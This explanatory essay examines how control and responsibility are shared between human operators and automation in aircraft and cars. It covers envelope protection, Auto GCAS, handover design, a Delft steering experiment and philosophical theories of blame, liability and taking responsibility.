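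John Lauber, head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, answered that an Airbus would not have got into that dive. The 747's autopilot had tried to hold altitude while the aircraft lost speed, until it reached its limits and disconnected. An Airbus A340 would have given up altitude to keep its speed. Lauber also objected that a button allowing an extra half g could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a stall, and that there were no data to base training on.

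Lauber argued that when an Airbus pilot pulls the stick all the way back to avoid the ground, the computers select the best climb angle, retract the speed brakes and apply take-off thrust. The aircraft loses less height than it would under manual control, and the pilot does not have to worry about overstressing it. A hard limit can therefore reduce a pilot's authority while increasing the pilot's ability. The consistency rule allows this, provided that the pilot is no longer responsible for manoeuvres beyond the limit.

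Airbus states that the protections remain available after any single system failure but that some or all can be lost after certain multiple failures. The pilots then regain the authority that the lost protections had limited, while already dealing with several failures. According to Flight Deck Friend, the crew cannot manually select the mode without protections.

According to Airbus, accidents involving loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. This is a manufacturer's figure, and newer aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways. The figure also does not settle the dispute between Rogers and Lauber, because Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787 among the aircraft with such systems. An industry safety recommendation in SKYbrary's *SE040* likewise calls for protection in new designs "using hard or soft limits" without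 choosing between them.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Warnings alone can work well when the crew is alert and has time. Billings reported that accidents in which crews flew a working airliner into the ground declined sharply after ground proximity warning systems arrived in 1975. These systems only give warnings, and the pilots must carry out the escape manoeuvre.

Fighter pilots, by contrast, can lose consciousness in hard turns, which reduces the probability *w* of responding to a warning to zero. They can also become disoriented and pull the wrong way. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics attributing 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to collisions with the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the company developed with the Air Force and NASA, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain.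 If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that the system switches itself off if, for example, it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is. Acting on bad data could cause a crash, as it did in the Boeing 737 MAX. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) includes requirements that the recovery not injure the pilot, damage the airframe or lead to uncontrollable flight.

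To meet the second requirement, engineers had to find out how long pilots would wait before pulling up themselves. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. An automatic recovery that began before this point would be a nuisance, so the system has to act between this point and the last moment at which it can still avoid the ground. Lyons and colleagues call this interval the "nuisance budget". Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot, told Aviation Today (2018) that testing had shown that the last point at which an alert pilot could prevent a crash was 1.5 seconds. If the pilot has not reacted by then, the system can treat the situation as an emergency.

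At that point the pilot has very little ability left, and an override can make things worse. According to the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, the test team at first let pilots override the system at all times, because pilots insisted on final authority. Tests then showed that the aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude if the pilot overrode the system for just 0.3 seconds, so the team made the system ignore the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery. The pilot can still pull harder, and can deliberately cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, but cannot override it by accident.

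*Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports Israel's decision to fit its F-16s with an American ground collision avoidance system. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system started to recover the aircraft before the student woke and pulled up harder.

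Such counts come from the system's maker and depend on judging what would have happened without it. The accident record is stronger evidence. The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 with the system had flown into the ground in more than eight years of service. The US Navy is also about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

Pilots can switch the system off altogether, so its success also depends on their willingness to leave it on. The 15 test pilots interviewed by Lyons and colleagues trusted it mainly because it gave no false alarms. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on the system, said that pilots who had first resisted it completely changed their minds within weeks of its introduction. This fits the simulator findings, since Auto GCAS mostly does what the pilot has failed to do. The system also creates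 a risk that pilots will fly more aggressively because they expect it to save them.

### Which responsibility moves, and to whom?

The equations that favour machine action contain no term for responsibility. If designers follow them, someone must still decide what the operator should stop answering for. Applying the consistency rule to the four designs gives different answers:

| Design | Example | Responsibility that should leave the operator | Who could receive it |
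|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only advises | Ground proximity warning | None, if the warning leaves enough time to act | The maker answers for the quality of the warning |
| Operator can push through a limit | Boeing 777 | None for exceeding or respecting the limit, if the operator can judge which is right | The maker answers for where resistance begins |
| Operator cannot exceed a limit | Airbus in normal operation | The duty to perform any manoeuvre beyond the limit | The maker that set the limit and the regulator that approved it |
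| Machine acts and the operator can then overrule it | Auto GCAS | The duty to avoid the ground once it is too late for a human, and liability for the recovery until the pilot can realistically cancel it | The developers and the air force that operates the system |

The operator still has other duties. A fighter pilot with Auto GCAS must avoid flying in ways that make a rescue likely, and still decides whether to switch the system off. An Airbus pilot remains responsible for everything the limits allow.

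Aviation law has not made these transfers, and the pilot in command is still responsible for the outcome of the flight. In a 2020 presentation, the FAA asked whether responsibility and liability might shift from the pilot to an engineer or a company, and contrasted pilot liability with product liability. Product liability most clearly covers a machine that acts wrongly, such as a car that brakes on an empty road. It is less clear who should be responsible when a machine is designed not to act. Suppose that Auto GCAS cannot verify its sensor data and switches itself off, and the pilot then loses consciousness and crashes. The pilot could not prevent the crash, while the developers had decided in advance that the system should not act when in doubt. That may have been the right decision, but if the developers are not responsible for its result, no one else obviously is.

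## Control: how it is shared and handed over

Who should be held responsible for a crash depends partly on who was in control just before it, and the dashboard display may show this incorrectly. The 2012 framework by Flemisch's group distinguishes actual control, the influence that an objective observer outside the car would find each party to have, from notional control, the division that is supposed to be in force. A symbol on the display can represent notional control, but it has no effect on the steering. Similarly, a driver who presses a button to engage the automation may think that this hands over control, although the automation may be unable to accept it.

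### Control deficit and control surplus

A driver judges who is in control from the manual, the display and experience with the car. The automation has its own record, which may be a single software variable. If the two disagree, the result can be a control deficit, in which the driver believes that the automation is steering, the software has recorded that the driver is, and neither steers enough. For example, if a driver's knee nudges the wheel and disengages the system, and the driver misses the chime, a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres every second with nobody steering. In a control surplus, the driver and the automation each act as the one in control and may work against each other.

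A control deficit is usually more dangerous in a car than a surplus, because a car without enough control may crash. According to the framework, a surplus in highly automated driving mainly makes drivers less willing to accept the system, and the automation can correct it fairly easily by giving the driver more control. The driver can also feel a surplus because the wheel resists, whereas a deficit may go unnoticed until the car drifts. This ranking assumes that either the driver or the automation gives way quickly, because opposing steering inputs can cancel out.

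One way to reduce the risk of a deficit is to keep the driver's hands involved. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply forces to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel what the automation is doing. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) explain in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* that people who have only been supervising are slow to take over, partly because they have to move their hands and feet back to the controls, but mainly because they have to work out again what is happening on the road. A driver who has been in physical contact with the automation's steering can respond sooner, sometimes by reflex.

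### The HAVEit handover

The HAVEit project, which ran from 2008 to 2011, guarded against deficits with "interlocked" transitions. Schieben (2012), in *The HAVEit project*, also called this a handshake: one partner hands over control only when the other has confirmed taking it. A handover to the driver had five steps:

1. The automation predicts that its ability will soon fall, for example because it is approaching the limits of what its sensors can handle.
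2. It alerts the driver with sounds and a visual message, and the marker on the display moves towards manual control. The automation keeps driving.
3. It looks for evidence that the driver has taken over, such as hands on the wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a button press that selects a lower level of automation. It also monitors the driver's attention.
4. Once it has this evidence, it releases control. Prospective responsibility for the driving passes to the driver at the same time.
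5. If the driver does not respond, it brings the car to a safe stop and keeps it there until the driver takes over.

The automation also started a handover if it detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. This gave the driver more of the driving, because the designers wanted a driver who could still carry out the duties of the role. If the driver did not respond, the vehicle came to a safe stop instead.

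The third step is the hardest to get right. Hands on the wheel are evidence that the driver can influence the car, but they may not yet know what is around the car. For a few seconds, a driver who grabs the wheel when the alarm sounds could therefore have the duty to drive without the ability to do so.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for how automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads without the driver's input, hand control back to the driver. During a takeover request, the system must keep driving and make the warning more urgent within four seconds. It must wait at least ten seconds before it begins a safe stop, except after a severe failure. If the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off. Looking at the road ahead or at a mirror counts as attentive, so the check does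 not establish whether the driver has understood the situation.

The early simulator tests of HAVEit were small. Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Highly Automated Driving*, compared eight drivers in a highly automated car with eight who drove manually on a 50-minute motorway course. Drivers of the automated car had no serious difficulty taking over when prompted, and were especially fast when they could predict the system's limits. They reacted later than the manual drivers to sudden events the system had not detected. Some never noticed the visual feedback, which is a reason not to rely on a symbol to show who is in control. Drivers also complained that they still had to pay attention, and said they would rather drive than watch for situations where they had to take over.

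Schieben, Temme and colleagues (2011) tested transitions with another eight people in *How to interact with a highly automated vehicle*. All eight noticed when the system refused a transition and handled the refusal safely, so they did not mistake a request for a completed handover. Takeover requests caused some problems, which the researchers attributed to an overly conservative design.

### The override HAVEit kept

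In an emergency too fast for the driver to handle, HAVEit's system could switch to full automation, but the driver kept the override the law required. The override does no harm if the driver leaves the controls alone, and it is useful if the automation brakes for something the driver can see is not there. It is dangerous if a startled driver grabs the wheel during an evasive manoeuvre, since even a brief override can undo a rescue, as in the F-16 tests. Under the United Nations regulation, a driver's steering overrides the system only above a threshold of force and duration meant to prevent unintentional overrides.

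The same regulation departs slightly from the principle that HAVEit followed. According to its introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but a later provision allows the system to delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of collision has passed. The two statements do not formally conflict, because overriding a system is different from switching it off, but a driver who wants the system to stop intervening may have to keep overriding it.

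Designers could state in advance that the driver has no duty to use the override in such an emergency, so that the driver is not blamed for not using it, although a court might not accept this.

### An experiment with silent failures

A handover handshake works only if the machine detects that it needs help. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied what drivers do and feel when the machine fails to detect this, in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They recruited 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way rural road with oncoming vehicles. The simulator held the speed at 50 km/h, so the drivers controlled only the steering.

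Each participant drove one trial manually, four with haptic shared control and four with traded control. Under traded control, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than a small torque (0.2 newton metres), and it gradually resumed once the torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. A light grip was therefore enough to hand control back to the automation, unlike in HAVEit.

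In every automated trial, the automation steered into a motorcyclist's path without warning, and the car would have hit the motorcyclist if the driver had not intervened. The experimenters had told participants that the system was still in development and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

After each automated trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from a list of properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. One of these was "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The other four were about whether the car understood the driver's intentions, whether the driver understood the car, whether they were working together, and whether the driver felt responsible for the driving task. The last two statements were about safety and trust.

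The researchers also predicted how eight measures of behaviour would differ between the modes:

| Measure | Prediction for shared steering, compared with traded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | Confirmed (*p* < 0.001) |
| Driver's maximum steering torque | Lower | Confirmed (*p* < 0.001) |
| Minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | Confirmed (*p* = 0.03) |
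| Number of takeovers | Higher | Confirmed (*p* < 0.001) |
| Conflict between driver's and automation's steering torques | Lower | No difference found (*p* = 0.42) |
| Rate of steering reversals | Lower | No difference found (*p* = 0.99) |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | Lower | No difference found (*p* = 0.36) |
| Deviation from the automation's planned path | Larger | No difference found (*p* = 0.48) |

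The two largest differences, in reaction time and takeovers, were each about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations. They are hard to interpret because the researchers had to define both measures differently in each mode. With shared steering, a reaction or takeover began when the driver's torque started to conflict with the automation's. With traded steering, it began when the driver's torque made the automation release the steering. Some of the difference may come from these definitions. Time to collision was defined the same way in both modes, so the longer times with shared steering are better evidence that it was safer here, but that effect was much smaller.

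### What predicted the ratings

George and colleagues then tested 15 predicted relationships between behaviour and ratings, and confirmed one. The more the driver's and automation's torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, *p* = 0.001). This result would remain significant after a standard correction for 15 tests, which requires *p* to be below about 0.003. The car followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to the driver, so drivers can evidently feel understood by a machine that isn't responding to them if its path happens to suit them.

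Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later to the failure reported more control (slope 0.24, *p* = 0.014), but this second statistically significant relationship would not survive the statistical correction. If it is real, drivers who felt in control may have become complacent and reacted late. The researchers doubted this because the shared mode had both higher control ratings and faster reactions. They suggested instead that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. But their statistical model already adjusted for the mode, so complacency could still explain differences within each mode. Under either explanation, drivers' ratings are a poor substitute for measuring actual control, because an engineer would normally say that a driver who reacts sooner has more control.

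The data did not support the other 13 predictions, including both about responsibility. Drivers did not feel detectably more responsible when they took over more often (*p* = 0.90) or when the car departed further from the automation's path (*p* = 0.77). With only 24 drivers, the study could have missed modest effects. It also measured each feeling with a single question, and drivers in a simulator face no physical danger. Both steering modes were deliberately simple, without the takeover requests or warnings that a real car might give, so the results don't show that shared steering is better in general.

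### Felt responsibility and felt control

Drivers rated their control higher with shared steering than with traded steering. They also reported understanding the car better, working together with it more, and feeling safer and more trusting. Their ratings for responsibility were high in both modes and did not differ significantly, so on average, feeling more in control did not go with feeling more responsible. This comparison was exploratory, because the researchers had not predicted how the ratings would differ between modes. They also did not report whether individual drivers who felt more in control felt more responsible.

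The drivers' written comments suggest that control and felt responsibility can be connected at times. One driver felt less responsible in the traded mode when not physically engaged with the wheel, and another felt less responsible in the shared mode when the wheel forced the car into certain moves. But a third knew they were responsible even when they were not actively controlling the car. Some comments linked responsibility to distrust of the system or to dangerous situations, and others described feeling less responsible on straight or quiet roads.

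The instructions probably explain much of the overall result. Participants were told that they remained fully responsible, and George and colleagues concluded that telling drivers this was enough for them to accept it, even where the system's limitations might have made the duty hard to fulfil. A near-collision with a motorcyclist in every automated trial also reminded them of their responsibility. Drivers who go months without a failure may come to feel less responsible, and about 14 minutes of driving is too short to rule that out. If people accept responsibility because they are told to, a manufacturer cannot treat their acceptance as evidence that they have enough control to fulfil it.

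## Responsibility: whether it may exceed control

The drivers in the Delft experiment accepted responsibility for a car that they only partly controlled. Whether they were right to do so depends on what they accepted, because being "responsible" for a crash can mean having a duty to prevent it, having to explain it afterwards, having to pay for the damage or deserving blame. The consistency rule is much more plausible for some of these meanings than for others.

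### Hart's ship captain

In 1967 the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished the main senses of "responsibility" with a story about a sea captain. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Some people thought he was insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He insisted that winter storms were responsible for the wreck. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court found him responsible for the lost lives and property.

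Hart sorted these uses into four kinds, which *Hart on Responsibility* lists and assesses:

- Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as the captain's duty to keep the passengers safe.
- Causal responsibility is having brought something about. Storms can have it as well as people.
- Liability responsibility is being open to punishment, blame or a claim for compensation.
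- Capacity responsibility is having the mental powers to understand what one is doing and to control one's behaviour. This is what the doctors were judging.

Three further distinctions are useful. Prospective responsibility is the obligation to see to it that something happens, and it often comes with a role but need not. In Gunnar Björnsson's *Normative Responsibilities*, a person can be responsible for saving a child without having caused the danger, simply because nobody else can. Answerability is having to explain one's conduct. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats the ability to explain oneself as the basic kind of responsibility and thinks Hart concentrated too much on blame. In Gardner's account, a responsible agent can offer justifications and excuses, even if they are bad ones. Blame also differs from liability to pay, although Hart's third kind includes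 both. An insurer pays for a shipwreck, for example, though nobody thinks it did wrong.

The consistency rule does not apply to two of these senses. Causal responsibility is a fact about what happened, and nobody assigns it. A passenger who faints onto an aircraft's controls, for example, may cause a crash without any authority, ability or control. Capacity responsibility is itself a kind of ability, so it makes little sense to ask whether it exceeds ability. The rule can only limit the responsibilities that people assign, accept or impose: duties, answerability, liability and blame.

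### The argument from control

The rule is easiest to defend for blame. The argument has two premises:

1. It is unfair to blame people for an outcome that they did not control.
2. The operator did not control the outcome.
3. Therefore, it is unfair to blame the operator for the outcome.

Premise 1 is a version of the control principle. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) trace the principle to the philosopher Thomas Nagel and defend a narrow form that covers blame but not every kind of moral assessment. They then ask how much control blame requires, using a distinction drawn by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Regulative control includes the power to act otherwise or to bring about a different result. Guidance control requires only that the action come from the person's own way of making decisions, and that this way of deciding respond to reasons.

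Suppose a driver sees a pedestrian and decides out of spite not to brake, unaware that the brakes have failed. The driver could not have stopped the car and so lacked regulative control over the collision. But the driver had guidance control over the decision, because it was the driver's own and a good reason could have changed it. Others can fairly blame the driver for deciding not to brake, but it is less clear that they can fairly blame the driver for the pedestrian's injuries, which would have happened anyway.

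For outcomes like these injuries, Fischer and Ravizza add that the result must depend on what the person did. Van de Poel and Sand show why this is hard to state exactly. In an example they take from Björnsson, three people each pour some of a substance into a lake, unaware of the others. Any two portions are enough to poison it, so the lake would still have been poisonous if one of them had held back. On Fischer and Ravizza's test, none of the three controlled the outcome, yet it seems wrong to excuse them all. On the measure that Halpern reviews, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the outcome would depend on what that person did if one of the others held back.

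Van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker test: the person's action need only make a difference in at least one possible scenario. They concede that this may be too weak, since almost anyone aboard a ship could make a difference to its safety in some scenario. The right test probably lies somewhere between the two, and until someone finds it, premise 1 is plausible but imprecise. Even so, the lake example shows that people who neglect a duty cannot always escape blame on the grounds that the harm would have happened anyway. The harm may have been inevitable only because others were neglecting the same duty.

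### Moral luck

Moral luck, in which chance seems to affect how much blame a person deserves, challenges premise 1 more directly. Suppose two drivers speed down the same street. One hits and kills a child who runs into the road, while the other gets home without incident. Most people blame the first driver far more, although neither controlled whether a child would appear. If the extra blame is fair, people can deserve blame for something that was partly outside their control.

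Nagel thought that bad luck could increase a driver's blame only if the driver had already done something wrong. In his view, a careful driver who kills a child will feel terrible but has no reason for self-reproach. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, object that no sharp line separates faultless drivers from guilty ones. Even careful drivers put other people at some risk, often on unnecessary trips. They argue that it would be absurd if luck had no effect on the blame of a perfect driver but a large effect on that of a driver only slightly at fault.

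That objection works against a sudden jump in blame. A defender of moral luck could reply that the effect of luck grows gradually with the seriousness of the fault, so a driver who was going slightly too fast deserves only slightly more blame for a death. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would still reject the extra blame because they think the concept of moral luck is mistaken.

The dispute over moral luck matters less to the consistency rule than one might expect, because on either view a driver or pilot who did nothing wrong deserves no blame, however bad the result. The views differ on the two speeding drivers, who deserve equal blame for speeding if moral luck is an illusion. If it is real, the one who killed the child deserves more.

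### Earlier choices

Premise 2 does not specify when the operator lacked control. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to save the ship by the time the storm arrived, but this does not excuse him, because he could have stayed sober. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing. If someone had no control when the harm occurred, we look for an earlier time when they did and judge what they chose then.

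Tracing requires knowledge as well as control. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) explains that most theories of blame require that a person knew, or should have known, that the harm might result. Philosophers disagree about when someone "should have known". Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew to be wrong. George Sher holds that ignorance can be blameworthy if it comes from the person's own beliefs, desires and dispositions.

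The difference matters for a pilot who has not noticed that their skills have faded. On Zimmerman's view, others can blame the pilot only if the pilot knowingly did wrong earlier, for example by skipping a training session, whereas on Sher's view ordinary complacency may be enough. Hart's captain is an easier case because he presumably knew he should not be drunk at sea.

Tracing can also go too far. Everyone who has a car accident chose to get into a car. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider whether this choice could make the user of a fully autonomous car responsible for a crash that the user could not prevent. They conclude that the user took the same risk as every other user and was unlucky. They therefore argue that all users should share the costs through a tax or compulsory insurance, and that nobody should blame the unlucky one.

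Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that a user could have a duty to watch the road and intervene, but only while people are able to. They cite German statistics from 2005 to 2009, when cars had on average one accident involving injury for every 1.46 million kilometres. If an autonomous car did better, its user would have to stay alert for an event that might occur once in two million kilometres. They doubt that many people could.

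If a user never had a real chance to intervene, they argue, officially blaming the user for inattention is a form of defamation, because it falsely and publicly accuses the user of causing a death through carelessness. Blame is therefore harder to justify than a requirement to pay into a compensation fund, which need not imply that anyone was careless.

### Captains, parents and employers

People often answer for what others do. Flemisch and colleagues give two examples in their 2012 paper. If a parent leads a young child by the hand across a busy road and something goes wrong, others will hold the parent completely responsible. If an airline captain's less experienced co-pilot causes an accident while flying, others will usually hold the captain responsible as well.

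These examples appear to conflict with the framework's own requirement that whoever has more control should carry more responsibility. The captain, for instance, was not flying. The framework's broad definition of ability removes part of the conflict, since a captain with a good co-pilot counts as "able" to do whatever the co-pilot can do. The captain also has the authority to take over at any time, just as the parent can carry the child out of danger.

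But suppose the co-pilot makes a sudden mistake just above the runway, or the child pulls free and runs. The captain and the parent then still have authority but may lack the ability to prevent the accident. If it is right to hold them responsible anyway, either the rule is wrong or people mean something by "responsible" that the rule does not cover.

Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, supports the second explanation. Adams argues that a ship's captain is responsible for getting everyone to their destination safely, not merely for trying. The captain can be responsible for the outcome without being at fault, but this responsibility is not necessarily a reason for blame or punishment.

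Adams's main example is Ed, a building contractor who agrees to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. Ed does everything sensibly, but an unlikely combination of strikes, accidents and bad weather delays the work. He owes the college an apology and an explanation, and he may have to accept a lower payment however good the explanation is. Adams thinks this can be fair. Ed chose the subcontractors and the schedule, he was in a position to coordinate the whole project, and he stood to profit from it. The college also got less than it had agreed to pay for.

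Part of this reasoning comes from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, whom Adams quotes. Honoré held that it is fair for people who stand to gain from an uncertain situation to bear the losses too, provided they had some control over it or chose to enter it. Adams accepts this but adds that being forced to make large bets can be unjust even when the odds are fair.

Honoré's principle supports making the airline pay for the co-pilot's error more than it supports making the captain pay, because the airline earns the profits and chooses the crews, the training and the schedules. The law often works this way. Under vicarious liability, employers pay for harm done by their employees. Under strict liability, the owner of a dangerous substance may have to pay for a leak that the owner did nothing to cause.

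Adams draws a further reason for employers' liability from injuries at work. Employers must usually compensate employees even for injuries caused by the employee's own unintentional lapse. Everyone makes such mistakes, and the employer's business makes them so harmful. Employers normally meet this obligation by buying insurance.

Liability to pay can therefore exceed control over the event. Employers still have other kinds of control, because they can make the work safer, insure it or stop doing it. Philosophers disagree about whether liability requires even this much control. According to van de Poel and Sand, Hart thought that moral liability requires blame, while Honoré thought that having caused the harm may sometimes be enough. Honoré's example is a driver who hits a pedestrian who is entirely at fault. The driver must still stop, call an ambulance and help, and the only control this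 duty requires is the ability to help after the collision.

Parents can have duties without profit or consent, and Adams bases these duties on the child's need for care. He defends making parents pay for damage their children do as something like liability insurance for the child, and rejects the assumption that the parents must have been at fault.

Adams also considers enslaved people whose masters forced them to look after children. He thinks the carer could still have a binding responsibility to the child, even though the arrangement was extremely unjust. This weakens a possible inference from the consistency rule, that a duty does not bind if an employer assigned it unfairly. The person given the duty may still owe something to those who depend on them. For example, a captain with an impossible job can have a serious complaint against the airline and still owe the passengers every effort.

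The rule can accommodate command responsibility because the commander's offence is a failure of supervision. This looks like a harder case only because it can lead to punishment. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) cites the Nuremberg trials, at which judges found commanding officers partly responsible for what their troops did. But modern law requires that the commander had control. The Rome Statute of 1998, which established the International Criminal Court, covers crimes by forces under a commander's effective control, if the commander knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures against them.

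### Taking responsibility

In the discussion so far, other people assign the responsibility. Some philosophers argue that people can also make themselves responsible for things outside their control, and sometimes ought to. Boll (2024), in *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility*, describes a recent surge of interest in this idea, with examples that include faultless accidents, historical injustices and the results of AI systems.

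Much of the debate starts from a case described by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills or injures a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought something would be wrong with the driver if he felt only the regret that a bystander would feel.

David Enoch's *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011) explains this without saying that the driver is responsible for the accident from the start. Enoch distinguishes three groups of events. People are responsible for their own actions, whether they acknowledge it or not. Other events, such as Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, are too distant for a person today to take responsibility for them. In between are events such as the actions of one's young children or one's country, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. Enoch argues that people are not initially responsible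 for these but can become responsible by an act of will, and may have a moral duty to do so.

This lets Enoch accept Williams's observation about the driver while denying moral luck. Bad luck gives the driver a new duty but does not make him a worse or more blameworthy person. Many duties arise by chance, such as a duty to help someone who happens to collapse nearby.

Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, thinks Enoch's view sometimes adds an unnecessary step. Goetze imagines a father, Alex, whose teenage daughter commits an armed robbery that he did nothing to bring about. It seems wrong for Alex to treat the crime as no concern of his, but Goetze locates the fault in his failure to apologise or help the victims. On Enoch's view, Alex has first failed to accept an obligation to do these things, whereas Goetze thinks he already had that obligation because he is the girl's father.

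Enoch had anticipated this kind of objection with two versions of the lorry driver. The first never visits the injured child in hospital, while the second visits once and then stops. Enoch says that the first has failed to take responsibility, whereas the second has taken it but not lived up to it. In his view, an account that gives both drivers the same obligations from the outset would miss this difference. Goetze replies that such an account can describe the difference, since the first driver has fulfilled none of his obligations and the second has fulfilled some.

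They disagree about when the obligations begin, but neither claims that Alex or the driver deserves blame. According to Goetze, the American philosopher Susan Wolf goes further, encouraging people to take responsibility generously when its limits are unclear, which she considers a virtue. Goetze is sympathetic but thinks accepting fault for things one did not do would be excessive. Taking responsibility can instead mean accepting or fulfilling obligations to explain, apologise and repair.

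Goetze's own theory is that these obligations depend on how closely an event is connected with a person's identity and agency. This explains why a parent owes more than a stranger, but Goetze admits that the degree of connection can be hard to judge. The idea can also be abused. Goetze's example is that others expected Muslims to answer for terrorist attacks after 11 September 2001, a demand Goetze thinks goes too far. A theory based on identity needs a way to rule out such demands, and the 2021 article does not fully develop one.

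Van de Poel and Sand argue that forward-looking responsibility may exceed control. In their example, a woman worries about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood but has no power over speed limits or road design. Others could not reasonably make her responsible for road safety, but she can take on that responsibility herself and then seek the control she needs by organising her neighbours or running for the city council.

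Van de Poel and Sand argue that a person can reasonably accept responsibility that exceeds her control only if she has good grounds to believe that she can gain enough control. Accepting it may also be unwise if it would prevent her from fulfilling other duties. They think that if others give her a task beyond her control, such as solving the conflict in the Middle East, it can become her moral responsibility only if she voluntarily accepts it.

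### Can consent justify punishment?

Champagne and Tonkens apply the idea of voluntary acceptance to blame itself. They are replying to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly answer for the crimes of a fully autonomous military robot. He reasoned that the robot cannot suffer, so it cannot be meaningfully punished, and that its programmers and commanders did not control its choices. Sparrow objects that officers would sometimes be "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

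Champagne and Tonkens propose that a senior officer or political leader sign a "blank check". Before the robots are deployed, this person would publicly accept blame and punishment for whatever they do, and would also receive the praise if they do well. The office would require accepting these terms. Champagne and Tonkens compare this with a ship's captain, whose job includes accepting blame for the crew's actions even when no clear chain of causes leads back to the captain. They regard the arrangement as scapegoating without the arbitrariness, because the person has given informed consent. Under their proposal, the robots should not be deployed unless someone is willing to sign.

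The proposal would give leaders a strong reason to be careful, but it does not distinguish between two situations. If a leader deploys robots recklessly, others can already blame the leader for that decision, which he or she controlled, without an advance agreement. The agreement matters only if the leader took every reasonable precaution and the robots committed a crime anyway. Consent may then justify making the leader resign or making the state compensate the victims, just as Ed's contract justifies a lower payment, but it is much less clear that consent justifies punishment. A court that convicts a leader publicly declares him or her guilty of wrongdoing, and signing an agreement in advance does not make the leader guilty. This is the defamation objection again, although Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin did not direct it at this proposal.

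Responsibility for what others do on one's behalf has limits even when no robots are involved. Garcia-Godinez argues that people who authorise a proxy to act for them are not automatically responsible for everything the proxy intends to do on their behalf. Their responsibility depends on what power they gave the proxy, and they deliberately remove this limit if they give the proxy unrestricted power.

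*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), by contrast, argues that autonomous AI does not create a responsibility gap. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any gap in military accountability to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to the technology. If so, tracing should usually lead to someone who made a bad decision. That may often be true, but even a careful institution can have an accident. Goetze's 2022 paper allows for this, arguing that computing professionals may not deserve blame for harm done by their systems but still have an obligation to take responsibility for it.

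### What each kind of responsibility requires

How much control a person needs, and when, therefore depends on the kind of responsibility:

| Kind of responsibility | Is control at the moment of harm necessary? | What is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Duty assigned by others | Usually, if the duty is to intervene at that moment | Power to monitor and intervene in the circumstances the duty covers |
| Duty taken on voluntarily | No | A reasonable prospect of gaining enough control |
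| Answerability | No | Reasonable grounds to think that the person had control, and the ability to explain |
| Liability to compensate | No | A fair basis for bearing the risk, such as profit or consent, and a way to pay or insure |
| Duty to help or apologise afterwards | No | A close enough connection to the harm, and the ability to act now |
| Blame and punishment | No, if there was control earlier | A wrongful choice within the person's control, whose risks the person knew or should have known |

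Of the forms of responsibility, answerability requires the least control. Van de Poel and Sand, who call it accountability, give the example of someone who slaps another person during a conversation. The victim can reasonably demand an explanation, even if the slap turns out to have been involuntary, caused by a seizure. An investigator can likewise question a pilot without first establishing that the pilot was in control.

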